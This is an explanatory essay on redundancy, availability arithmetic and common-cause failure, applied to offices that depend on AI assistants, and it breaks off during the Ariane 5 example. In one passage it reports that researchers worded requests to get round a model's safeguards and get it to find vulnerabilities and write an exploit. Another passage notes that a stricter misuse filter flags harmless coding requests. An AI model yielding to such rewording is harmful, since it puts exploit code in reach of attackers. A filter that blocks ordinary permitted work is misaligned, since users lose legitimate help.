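# Redundancy and single points of failure: why keep independent channels of control when one is far more capable

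## Control channels, fallbacks and single points of failure

Electropedia's entry *redundancy* (2015), part of the vocabulary that the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes for engineers, defines the term as the "provision of more than one means for performing a function". A note adds that the extra means can be deliberately different from the first, so that one kind of fault is less likely to stop both. Hospitals keep diesel generators that sit idle on ordinary days, and sailors with satellite navigation still carry paper charts, which are worse in almost every way. Both backups cost money but are useful only when the main system fails.

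In the textbook case of redundancy, the backup is as good as the original, such as a second pump beside the first. The paper chart is a harder case because one tool is far more capable than all the others, which start to seem unnecessary. People who work with AI assistants increasingly face the same problem.

A *control channel* is a way for a person to turn intentions into results. For example, someone who wants a contract translated can give it to an AI assistant or a rival assistant, translate it themselves with a dictionary, or pay a translator, and each of these is a channel. A *dominant channel* can do everything the others can do, and more. Dominance refers only to what a channel can do, so a dominant channel may still break down more often than the others. A *fallback* is a channel that someone keeps in case they lose the preferred one, and it may be much weaker.

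A *single point of failure* is a component whose loss alone stops the whole function. The US Department of Defense standard *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) describes how to work through a design part by part and record what each part's failure would do. It defines a "single failure point" as the failure of an item that would bring down the system and for which neither redundancy nor an "alternative operational procedure" compensates. A designer can therefore remove a single point of failure without adding a duplicate, provided that the people involved have another way of doing the job.

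*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) applies much the same test to the AI systems that financial firms rely on. A firm's dependency on a system is *substitutable* if the firm can switch to another model or provider within acceptable time and effort. It is *degradable* if the service can fall back to a reduced or non-AI path, such as a manual process. It is *irreducible* if no viable fallback exists, so the service fails when the system does. A bank that replaces its rule-based payment monitoring with a machine-learning model has a degradable dependency as long as it maintains the old rules. If it scraps them and has no other path, the dependency becomes irreducible, even though the model is unchanged.

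### Reliability, robustness and resilience

Here, reliability means rarely failing, robustness means working under disturbance, and resilience means recovering or continuing after a loss. These terms overlap in ordinary speech and somewhat in the technical literature.

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) makes roughly the same distinctions. It is part of a framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is now revising. A reliable item performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. A robust system maintains its level of performance in a variety of circumstances. A resilient system can withstand unexpected adverse events, or can keep functioning through change and "degrade safely and gracefully when this is necessary".

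An assistant is reliable if it runs for a year without an outage, and robust if it also copes with crooked scans, bad spelling and five times the usual load. Neither property determines what will happen when the assistant is unavailable. That depends on the resilience of the people who use it, who are resilient if they can still answer their clients without it. Shelby points out that a regulated firm's AI system can be accurate, fair, well documented and properly overseen while the firm has no rehearsed way to carry on without it.

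Woods (2015) sorted the technical meanings of "resilience" into four groups, one of which treats it as a synonym for robustness. Woods prefers to use it to mean the opposite of brittleness. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018) describes brittleness as a rapid collapse of performance when events push a system past what it can handle. Woods argues that systems are generally more brittle than the people responsible for them realise, and that organisations under pressure to produce can unintentionally weaken the resources that let them extend their capacity.

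Woods's idea covers more than keeping a fallback. It includes noticing trouble early and inventing responses to events that nobody had listed, whereas a fallback is prepared for a loss that somebody has already imagined. *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering* gives a similarly broad description, in which a resilient system adjusts before, during or after a disturbance so that it can keep performing as required. A fallback is one fairly simple way of doing this, with the advantage that its contribution can be quantified.

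### Availability in series and in parallel

The *availability* of a channel is the share of time it works when called on, and its *unavailability* is one minus this. A course page at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology defines availability as either the portion of time an item functions or the probability that it is functioning at an arbitrary moment. The second definition lets us combine availabilities using the ordinary rules of probability.

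Engineers at Google, in *The Calculus of Service Availability*, use the standard formula:

availability = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR)

A channel with a mean time to failure (MTTF) of 99 hours and a mean time to repair (MTTR) of one hour has an availability of 99%. A channel with an MTTF of 99 days and an MTTR of one day has the same availability. Each is down for about 88 hours a year, but the first fails about 88 times and the second three or four times. Availability combines how often a channel fails with how long it stays broken, so two channels with the same figure can be very different in practice.

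A control channel's availability should also be measured from the user's side. Google measures outages this way, from the start of the malfunction until users see normal behaviour again. Electropedia's entry *availability* (2017) instead defines a product's availability on the assumption that "the required external resources are provided", so an assistant can be fully available while the office that uses it has no internet connection. Shelby adds a complication peculiar to AI, which is that a model can keep replying promptly and in the expected format while its answers get steadily worse. A monitor that checks only for replies will report a healthy service, so a channel should count as working only when its results are good enough to use.

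Components are in *series* when the whole works only if every one of them works. An online assistant is itself a series system: electricity, the office network, the internet connection, the login service and the provider's servers all have to function at the same time. If the components fail independently, the probability that all of them work is the product of the separate probabilities:

availability in series = a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ

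The Department of Defense's *Electronic Reliability Design Handbook* (1998) traces this formula to the German team behind the V-1 missile in the Second World War. Eric Pieruschka theorized that if one element survives with probability 1/x, then n identical elements all survive with probability (1/x)ⁿ. Engineers sometimes call this Lusser's law, after Robert Lusser, a pioneer of reliability engineering.

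If a chain has ten components and each is down 1% of the time, the chain is up 0.99¹⁰ of the time, or about 90.4%. It is down the other 9.6%, about 35 days a year. *System reliability*, a university mathematics workbook, states the general rule that a series design is less reliable than its least reliable component, because the components' reliabilities are multiplied together and each is below one.

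Components are in *parallel* when the whole works as long as any one of them works. Here it is easier to start from failure. The system is down only when every component is down at once, and if failures are independent that probability is the product of the unavailabilities. The derivation in TU Berlin's *System Reliability* takes this step and then subtracts from one:

availability in parallel = 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aₙ)

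If two independent channels are each down 1% of the time, both are down at once 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the time, or 0.01%. That leaves the user with no working channel for about 53 minutes a year, compared with about 3.7 days with a single channel.

Small unavailabilities approximately add for components in series and multiply for components in parallel. Ten components in series, each unavailable 1% of the time, give 10% by addition, while the exact figure is 9.6%. Google budgets downtime by adding in this way. A service that aims for 99.99% availability may be down for 53 minutes a year. If it critically depends on five independent services, each with 99.999% availability, they use up 26 of those minutes and leave 27 for the service's own faults. Google's rule of thumb is therefore that a critical dependency needs one more 9 of availability than the service that relies on it.

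The parallel formula is easy to misuse because it assumes that failures are independent. By that formula, three copies of some data, each unavailable 0.1% of the time, would all be unavailable at once only a billionth of the time. *The Calculus of Service Availability* gives this calculation but discounts it, because in practice the correlation between failures "is never zero". A shared cause can take out several copies at once, so three copies are still much better than one, but not nearly as good as the formula suggests.

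The formula also assumes that the components do the same job, since only then does it make sense to say that the system works if any component works. Here, this assumption matters as much as independence. Two identical pumps meet it, but a frontier AI assistant and a clerk with a pen do not.

### An office with three channels

In this fictitious example, a small office can do its work through three channels. All its numbers are invented, and the unit of value could be any currency.

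| Channel | What it is | Distinct results it can produce | Worth per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | An AI assistant | 1,024 | 100 |
| B | A rival AI assistant | 256, all within A's reach | 60 |
| C | Work by hand | 16, all within B's reach | 20 |

Channel A is down 1% of the time. A channel's worth is what the office earns on a day when it relies on that channel. When all three channels work, the office earns 100 rather than the sum of their worths, 180, because B and C could only do jobs that A would have done anyway. The counts of results are powers of two, which makes them easy to convert into bits, the unit of *empowerment*, a formal measure of how much a person's actions can influence later states of the world.

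Earnings fall more slowly than coverage. B covers a quarter of A's results but earns 60% as much, and C covers one in 64 but earns a fifth as much. These figures are an assumption, but a reasonable one for many workplaces, where a few routine jobs bring in a good part of the money. The profile would differ in other offices.

Is A a single point of failure? That depends on which function one has in mind. If the function is "earn something today", the answer is no, since the office can lose A and go on with B. For 768 of the 1,024 results, however, A is the only channel, and its loss stops them completely. Another 240 results are within reach of both A and B, and the last 16 are within reach of all three. Suppose that B and C were also down 1% of the time and that all failures were independent. The 768 results would be out of reach 1% of the time, the 240 would be out of reach 0.01% of the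 time, and the 16 would be out of reach for about half a minute a year. (Nobody who has worked in an office will believe the last figure, and they will be right: whatever closes the building stops A, B and C together.)

Suppose the office's manager wants to cut costs. A works on 99 days out of 100, and on those days B and C add nothing. If the manager cancelled the subscription to B and let everyone forget how to do the job by hand, the office would still have the same 1,024 results in reach and earn the same 100 on those days. Why, then, should the office keep B and C?

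The example deliberately gives B and C no advantage over A, so any reason for keeping them has to come from the one day in a hundred when A is down. In practice, one assistant can seldom do everything its rivals can, and a user can often justify a second one because it is better at some particular task or cheaper for bulk work. The manager's reasoning is sound on the other 99 days, so the mistake, if it is one, is easy to make.

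### Hot standby, cold standby and split use

There are several ways to keep a fallback, and they differ in cost. The IEC's *Communication networks and systems for power utility automation* (2025), a technical report on redundancy in electricity systems, distinguishes standby arrangements, graded cold, warm or hot, from "active-active" ones, in which all the units work at once and may share the load.

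In *hot standby* the backup is running and ready to take over at once. The office would pay for B every month, give it the same files and templates as A, and keep staff logged in. In *cold standby* the backup is switched off until someone needs it. Channel C is like this if the staff once did the work by hand and the old forms are still in a cupboard. *Warm standby* lies in between. An example is an open account with B that contains none of the office's files. In *split use* the office sends some of its ordinary work through B every day, so there is no idle backup.

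Hot standby requires a steady fee. Cold standby costs little, but recovery takes time after a loss. Split use reduces output on every normal day. If the office sends a fifth of its work to B, and worth scales with the share of work, it produces 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 = 92 units a day instead of 100. In return for the lost 8 units, it gets constant evidence that B works and that the office's staff know how to use it.

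For machinery, there is an argument for leaving the backup switched off. PTC's *Standby Redundancy*, a reliability-software vendor's manual, calls standby more effective than running units in parallel, because waiting units fail at lower rates than running ones. Consider two identical units that each last 100 days on average in use, fail at a constant rate and are never repaired. If both run from the start, the first failure comes after 50 days on average and the survivor lasts another 100, for a total of 150 days. If the second unit starts only when the first fails, the pair lasts 200 days on average. This assumes that units fail only in use. Human skills tend to decay when unused, so the argument does not apply to channel C.

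The simple formula also assumes that the switch works. Changing over to a backup is a step in series with the backup, so both must work. If B is up 99% of the time but the changeover succeeds only nine times in ten, B is available to the office 0.9 × 0.99, or 89.1%, of the time. For jobs that either assistant can do, the office has neither available 0.01 × 0.109 of the time, or about 0.11%, compared with 0.01% under the simple formula. That is nine and a half hours a year instead of 53 minutes.

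The speed of the changeover also matters. Google's engineers automate it where they can, because a service with a target of 99.99% has probably used up its downtime allowance by the time a person steps in. An office that can tolerate days of downtime can switch more slowly, but how slowly depends on how long each outage in that 1% lasts. A cold standby that takes half a day to start recovers none of the time lost to 88 separate one-hour outages, but half of the time lost to day-long ones.

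## How access to a dominant provider is lost: outages, price rises and withdrawal

The office's assistant is down 1% of the time, but that figure covers only breakdowns. A customer can also lose a working service because the provider stops selling it, a government forbids it or the price goes up. When a provider or government decides to end access, the loss is called a *withdrawal*.

Someone choosing a fallback needs to know what could cause a loss of access, how much notice they would get, how long the loss would last, and how many customers it would affect at once. Recent cases differ widely on all four.

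| Case | Cause | Notice | Duration | Who lost access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's websites, November 2025 | Breakdown at a supplier | None | About 3 hours | Some web users |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Legal order | None | 19 days | All users |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | Provider's choice | About 2 weeks | Permanent | The few who still chose it |
| OpenAI's models in Cursor, 2026 | Provider's choice | 76 days | Intended as permanent, reversed by December | Users of one coding tool |

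The cause of a loss of access determines who can end it. In a breakdown, the provider and its customers both want service restored, and access returns when engineers fix the fault. After a commercial withdrawal, access returns only if the provider changes its mind. After a legal order, it returns when officials or a court lift the order, and the provider may be no more able than its customers to restore it.

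The length of a loss and the notice given before it determine which kind of standby is useful. A cold standby may take too long to start for a three-hour outage but is good enough for a loss of 19 days, and 76 days' notice leaves time to build a fallback from nothing. If the loss is permanent, the fallback becomes the main channel, so it has to be good enough to use indefinitely.

A provider with many customers is harder to replace when access is lost, because they may all turn to the same alternatives. One office that loses its assistant can easily find a translator, but translators will be busy if every office in the city loses its assistant on the same morning.

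### Outages

ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* summarises a study of AI outages by Ookla, a company that measures internet performance. The study covers 3.7 million reports that people in the United States made to Downdetector, a website where users report service problems, between 1 January 2025 and 16 April 2026. Ookla counted "high-signal disruption days", on which a service drew more than ten times its median daily number of reports. ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot together had six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two.

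The count therefore rose 8.5-fold, but the services did not necessarily become 8.5 times less reliable. NoCode.tech's *User-Reported AI Disruptions Surged 8.5× in a Year* notes that the data record complaints, not uptime or the length of each disruption. The data also omit disruptions that affected only users outside the United States. A user who hits a usage limit during a busy hour may file the same complaint as one who cannot log in.

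The definition of a disruption day also works against fast-growing services. Claude drew almost no reports until the middle of July 2025, roughly the first 195 of the 471 days. The median is the 236th value in the ranking of all days. If the early days are the lowest, Claude's median is only about the 41st lowest of the 276 later days, so Ookla is comparing each day with a fairly quiet one from after the service took off. If a provider's user base multiplied while its failure rate stayed the same, it would still record more disruption days towards the end of the period.

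ChatGPT, by contrast, had a monthly median of 2,157 reports a day in April 2025 and 1,166 a year later, so it probably needs well over 10,000 reports in a day to count as a disruption day. NoCode.tech gives 55,039 reports for ChatGPT on 4 February 2026 alone, more than a sixth of the 314,996 that Claude drew in the whole quarter. A ranking by disruption days could therefore differ considerably from a ranking by the number of people affected.

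IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*, a post on the engineering society's blog, gives a misleading "average" of 2,830 reports a day for Claude in March 2026. The month's total was 192,773, or about 6,200 a day. The lower number may be a median, since a few very bad days would raise the mean a lot but barely change the median.

Providers' own status records are a better source for availability. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's figures, Claude's API (the interface through which other software uses the model) was available about 99.05% of the time over the 90 days to late April 2026. That is roughly 20 hours of disruption, or close to the 1% unavailability of channel A in the invented office. Uptime Institute considers this level of availability substandard for enterprise services.

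An office that works only on weekdays has about 64 working days, or 514 working hours, in 90 days. If all 20 hours of disruption fell within those hours, the office would have had the API for only 96% of its working time. The true figure is probably between that and the round-the-clock figure, because some outages come from demand surges, which are likelier when many people are at work.

Providers also differ in how often outages happen and how long they last. NoCode.tech cites research from Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam in which ChatGPT had fewer incidents than Claude, but they took longer to resolve. A backup that is slow to start would therefore help an office that relies on ChatGPT more than one that relies on Claude.

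Many outages begin outside the AI model. Ookla separates four layers: the product that users see, the provider's own systems for routing requests and rationing capacity, the rented cloud computers they run on, and the network services that connect users to them. A failure in any layer can look the same to users.

On 18 November 2025 a fault in the network layer stopped some people from reaching OpenAI's websites for about three hours. OpenAI traced the errors to a faulty configuration that an outside networking provider had rolled out. ChatGPT's mobile apps and the API kept working throughout, so a user locked out of the website could easily have switched to the app on a phone. That would not have helped if the model itself had failed. A second provider doesn't help either if both go down together, as several did on 3 September 2026, according to the OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major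 AI Chatbots Globally* (2026).

### When the service answers but gets worse

The steady worsening of answers that Shelby described, or *silent degradation*, is harder to notice than an outage. The cause might be a new version of the model, a stricter filter, or a provider's attempt to serve more people with the same hardware.

An office can lose more from silent degradation than from an outage. If the office's channel A goes down for 20 working days, the staff notice on the first morning and move to B. The office then earns 60 units a day instead of 100 and loses 800 in total. If A stays up but half of its work becomes worthless, the office earns 50 a day, and the staff stay with A because the screen looks normal, even though B still works. After 20 days the office has lost 1,000 units, not counting any harm from bad translations that reached clients.

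A provider's status page gives little protection because it often covers a whole service or region rather than the particular model a customer uses. NoCode.tech recommends that customers record error rates and response times themselves. These records would reveal a slow service, but not wrong answers that arrive quickly. To detect those, the office would need to give A the same few jobs every week and have someone who can judge the results compare them with earlier ones. That person needs some of the skill that channel C depends on.

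Providers sometimes announce a degradation in advance. When Anthropic brought back its Fable 5 model in July 2026 after a suspension, it added a stricter filter against misuse in hacking. The company warned in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the filter would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When the filter blocks a request, the user is notified and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles it instead, so the customer loses the better channel for that request but has an automatic fallback.

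### A withdrawal by government order

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Both became unavailable three days later.

The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They worded their requests in a way that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. After the US government learned of this, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, which arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June.

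The letter required a licence before Anthropic could give any foreign person access to either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says this covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Reuters reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models.

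Americans could still legally use Fable 5, but they lost access too. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The number of customers who lose access can therefore depend on how well the provider can tell them apart. With a few weeks' notice, Anthropic might have built a nationality check, and far fewer people would then have lost access.

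Nobody outside the government could tell how long the suspension would last. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding and promised to restore access as soon as possible. On 14 June more than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the ban, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported. They complained that it had "taken the best models away from defenders". On 18 June four members of Congress from both parties wrote to Lutnick. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) contained twelve questions, including what criteria the department would use to restore access, on what timeline, and who would decide. Customers would have needed those answers to choose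 between waiting and switching.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June, a second letter from Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick as writing that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress". The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July, 19 days after it became unavailable. Customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services waited longer.

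Anthropic and the government still disagree about whether the order was necessary. Anthropic tested several older and weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and found that they could all identify the same vulnerabilities and produce the same exploit. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that such letters, unlike licence applications, did not require review by other departments.

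The legal basis is also in doubt. The order treated access to a model over the internet as an export of the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this "a considerable stretch", because a user who gets answers from the model never sees its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or source code. Mayer Brown adds that official advisory opinions had for years treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the suit did not restore access any sooner.

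The damage was probably much smaller than the headlines suggested. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few customers can have reorganised their work around it. Anthropic's other models stayed up, so most customers still had a somewhat weaker assistant that was already set up and familiar. Security teams that were using Mythos 5 to look for vulnerabilities had a harder time, since no general-release model could do as much. An order that covered all of a provider's models, after customers had relied on them for years, would be a much more serious test, and the June case offers little evidence about how customers would cope.

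### Withdrawal by the provider

OpenAI gave much longer notice when it decided to stop supplying Cursor, a popular AI coding tool that offers models from several companies. SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end the contract on 12 November.

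The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, because companies belonging to Elon Musk had broken them before. It gave 76 days' notice, the maximum under the contract, and kept the existing models available during that time but would not supply new ones.

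The planned cutoff would have affected little of Cursor's business. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, put OpenAI's models at about 5% of the platform's user traffic. Beam AI's *OpenAI Cut Off Cursor's Model Access*, a software vendor's blog post, recommends that companies write down this figure for their own work. The figure matters because the loss grows with it. If a replacement model is worth 60% as much as the lost one, as B is to A in the office, a platform that sends 5% of its work to the lost model loses 5% × 40%, or 2%, of its output, while a platform that sends everything there loses 40%.

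That 5% was an average, and a developer who used only OpenAI's models in Cursor stood to lose every model they used there. OpenAI offered those users ways around the cutoff, such as connecting Cursor to their own OpenAI account and paying by use, or installing OpenAI's coding assistant inside Cursor. Many of them would thus have kept access to the models after spending some money and an afternoon reconfiguring their setup.

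OpenAI later reversed the decision. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*, reported on 3 December that the two companies had made a new deal to keep OpenAI's models in the product, now called Grok Build. Developers who had moved their work elsewhere in the autumn had prepared for a permanent loss. Their preparations were not foolish, since they had no way of knowing that OpenAI would reverse the decision.

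Cursor was fortunate to be a large customer and to have 76 days' notice. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the Claude capacity it supplied directly to Windsurf, a competing coding tool. Varun Mohan, Windsurf's chief executive, said the company had received less than five days' notice. Press reports had said that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, though the deal was never completed. In both cases the provider acted because the customer had come, or seemed likely to come, under a competitor's control. A translation office faces much less of this risk than a software company that resells AI models.

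European law offers little help to customers whose provider cuts them off. The EU's rules on switching cloud services protect only customers who choose to leave, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026).

Providers also routinely withdraw old models, even when there is no dispute. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about two weeks after announcing it. By then the model accounted for only 0.1% of daily traffic, according to *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 Models in February 2026* (2026), a short summary of the announcement. If its share of users was similar, the change affected roughly 900,000 of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users.

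ChatAI's *OpenAI Pulls GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and More in Major ChatGPT Model Shift* (2026) describes some of those users, who preferred GPT-4o's tone and complained online about losing a chatbot they felt attached to. OpenAI had already removed GPT-4o briefly in 2025 and met a backlash. The newer models were more capable by most measures but could not provide the manner these users valued, so a channel that is better at most tasks may still be worse for some of the people who use it.

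Software developers kept their access to the retired models, which OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* said would remain available through the API. This gave a business that had built a product on GPT-4o more time than a person who talked to it in ChatGPT. API access can end too, and *Deprecations*, OpenAI's page for developers on model retirement, warns that preview models may disappear with as little as two weeks' notice. It advises against using them for critical work unless the customer can move quickly. If safety or legal concerns require a faster retirement, the company promises only as much notice as is reasonably possible.

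### Prices and usage limits

After a price rise, a customer keeps the service only for the jobs that are worth the new price. The provider's status page doesn't show this partial loss of access, because the service is still formally available to everyone.

Usage limits work in a similar way. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July 2026, Anthropic let subscribers on its Pro, Max and Team plans, along with some business customers, use it for up to half of their weekly allowance. After 7 July they had to pay for it with separate usage credits. Suppose the office's subscription to A had the same half-allowance limit, and the office normally used its whole allowance. It could do half of its work with A and half with B, and would earn 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 80 units a day. Without B, it would have to pay extra, do the rest by hand or leave it undone.

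Cursor's customers had already faced a similar price change. Until June 2025, the company's $20-a-month Pro plan included 500 fast requests a month. Cursor then replaced these with $20 worth of use at the prices that model makers charge developers. People who used cheap models for small jobs were little affected, but those who gave long tasks to expensive models ran out much sooner, and some received unexpected bills. After an outcry, Truell apologised in early July, and the company offered refunds for the unexpected charges but kept the new pricing system.

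Here too, the loss depended on what each customer used the service for. The same announcement could be a minor change in wording for one subscriber on the $20 plan and make the plan useless to another. Subscribers could complain effectively because they could switch to another provider, and having a second source generally limits what a provider can charge.

### Random hazards and hazards that grow with dependence

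Some of these losses are random from the customer's point of view. The faulty configuration that blocked OpenAI's websites in November 2025 would have blocked them whether the office used ChatGPT for every job or for one in twenty. Heavier reliance on ChatGPT would have disrupted more of the office's work that morning, but it would not have made the outage more likely.

Other losses, most clearly those caused by overload, become more likely as more people rely on a service. Surfing Complexity's *Grow fast and overload things* (2026), an engineering blog post, attributes many of the AI providers' troubles to demand that grew faster than they had predicted. The specialised chips that run the models are expensive and scarce, so a provider often can't add machines, though it can move capacity around or turn some requests away. Ookla's data fit this explanation, since Claude's disruptions clustered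 around surges in demand and the release of new models.

Dependence can also raise prices, because a provider has less reason to hold them down when its customers have forgotten how to work without it. Whether a government intervenes probably depends on a model's capability and reach. The June order covered only Anthropic's two newest and most powerful models, not its older ones. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that in the same month OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers, after a request from the government. Kessler told the House committee that AI companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate voluntarily. If officials worry most about the strongest models, the dominant channel is also the one most at risk of a sudden order.

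The difference between the two kinds of hazard matters for how much a customer gains by relying on a service less. Let *s* be the share of work that customers send through A, and *L* the loss per day when A is unavailable and all of the work has to move to B. If the chance of a loss on a given day is a fixed *h*, the expected loss is:

expected daily loss = s × L × h

Halving *s* halves the expected loss. Now suppose that the chance has a fixed part *h* and a part that grows in proportion to customers' reliance on A, *k* × *s*:

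expected daily loss = s × L × (h + k × s)

In the office's case *L* is 40, and *h* and *k* are each set at an invented figure of 1%. If customers send all their work through A, the chance of a loss is 2% and the office's expected loss is 0.8 units a day. If they all send only half, the chance falls to 1.5% and the expected loss falls by more than 60%, to 0.5 × 40 × 0.015 = 0.3 units a day.

A single small office can't achieve this alone. The overload and the government's concern depend on what millions of customers do, so if only one office cuts back, the chance of a loss stays at about 2% and its expected loss falls to 0.4. The rest of the gain is spread thinly among everyone else. Each office that moves its last piece of work to the dominant assistant also makes the service very slightly riskier for all the others, and none of them has a reason to take that added risk into account.

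Some evidence suggests that growth can make a provider more reliable. ChatGPT's median daily number of complaints fell by almost half between April 2025 and April 2026, while OpenAI was reporting more than 900 million weekly users. Providers learn from overload, and large ones can afford more spare capacity and better engineers. Surfing Complexity expects them to get better at recovering from surges but doubts that the surges will stop. Growth may therefore raise the risk of breakdowns for a while and lower it later. Experience running servers does not protect a provider from a government order, however, and a low rate of outages may encourage customers to give up the alternatives they would need if they lost access.

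## Independence: when two channels fail together

A second assistant protects the office only against failures that leave the second one working. The parallel formula holds only if a failure of A makes a failure of B no more likely. In a *common-cause failure*, one cause, such as a power cut or a supplier's mistake, disables several channels. Such causes can be much rarer than ordinary faults and still account for most of the time both channels are down.

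### The beta-factor model

In the mid-1970s Karl Fleming, a nuclear reactor engineer at General Atomic, proposed a simple correction, the *beta-factor model*. It splits each channel's unavailability *q* into two parts. A fraction *b*, the *beta factor*, comes from causes that also disable the backup. The rest, (1 − b) × q, comes from the channel's own faults, which the model treats as independent.

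Both channels are down if a shared cause is at work, which has probability b × q. They are also down if each happens to have a fault of its own at the same moment, which has probability (1 − b)q × (1 − b)q. Adding these gives:

both down ≈ b × q + ((1 − b) × q)²

The sum counts the overlap between the two cases twice, but the overlap is too small to matter. If A and B are each down 1% of the time, the results are:

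| Beta factor | Both down | Time per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% | 53 minutes |
| 1% | 0.02% | 1.7 hours |
| 10% | 0.11% | 9.5 hours |
| 50% | 0.50% | 44 hours |
| 100% | 1% | 88 hours |

The squared term is at most 0.01% here, so shared causes account for most double failures once the beta factor passes about 1%. At 10%, they add as much risk for the office as a changeover that fails one time in ten.

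Adding a third, equally reliable assistant to the office would help little if the causes that stop A and B together also stop the third. With a beta factor of 10%, the time when everything is down would fall from 0.108% to 0.100%, or by about 42 minutes a year. Halving the beta factor instead would reduce it by more than four hours a year.

For sensors and valves in safety equipment, the functional safety standard IEC 61508 uses beta factors between 1% and 10%, depending on how well the designers have separated the units. Nobody has a comparable table for AI providers. Joint failures are rare, so an estimate based on a few years of records may rest on one or two events. The beta-factor model also combines every shared cause into one number, so the office can't tell from it what to change.

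### Minimal cut sets

An engineer looks for the shared causes by examining what each channel depends on. A *cut set* is a set of failures that together stop the function. It is *minimal* if the function would survive had any one of those failures not happened. A single point of failure is a minimal cut set with one member.

Suppose the office wants an AI assistant to translate a document and can use either A or B. Unknown to the office, both run in the same rented data centre. Let N stand for a failure of the office's network, D for a failure of the data centre, and A and B for faults in each assistant's own systems. The office is stuck if this happens:

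N or ((A or D) and (B or D))

This simplifies to:

N or D or (A and B)

The minimal cut sets are therefore {N}, {D} and {A, B}. The set {D, A} would also stop the office, but it is not minimal because D alone is enough. The office believed it had two separate assistants, but the analysis shows that one supplier's failure would remove both.

To estimate the total unavailability, we multiply the probabilities within each set and add the products. If N and D are each down 0.1% of the time, and A and B are each down 0.9% of the time from faults of their own, the total is 0.1% + 0.1% + 0.0081%, or about 0.21%. D accounts for a tenth of each assistant's 1% unavailability, so this is the beta-factor model with *b* at 10%, with the office's own network (N) added.

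Work by hand needs neither the network nor the data centre, so it is a very dissimilar backup. If C stands for nobody being available to do the job by hand, the minimal cut sets become {N, C}, {D, C} and {A, B, C}, and no single failure in the diagram stops the translation. A fire alarm that empties the building, which the diagram omits, would still stop it. Cut sets include only the dependencies somebody has drawn, and customers often miss some because they seldom know who supplies their suppliers.

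### A fan disk and a software fault

On 19 July 1989 United Airlines Flight 232, a DC-10 with 296 people aboard, lost the use of its flight controls over Iowa. The aircraft had three hydraulic systems, and any one of them could have moved the controls well enough to fly. If each had failed independently on one flight in a thousand (an invented figure), all three would have failed together on one flight in a billion.

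A fan disk in the tail engine broke apart because a crack had grown from a flaw in the metal. Fragments cut the lines of two hydraulic systems in the tail, and the damage to the engine disabled the third. All three systems had lines or equipment near that engine, so the fan disk alone was a minimal cut set.

The crew steered by changing the thrust of the two remaining engines, a very poor substitute for flight controls. They crash-landed at the Sioux City airport, where 184 of the people aboard survived and 112 died. The manufacturer later removed the shared cause of failure without adding a fourth hydraulic system. It added a shutoff valve to one of the existing systems, so that damage in the tail could no longer drain it.

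On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, the Ariane 5 rocket carried two units for measuring its position and motion, one in use and the other on hot standby. The units were close together and identical in design, and both ran the same software, which engineers had carried over from Ariane 4.

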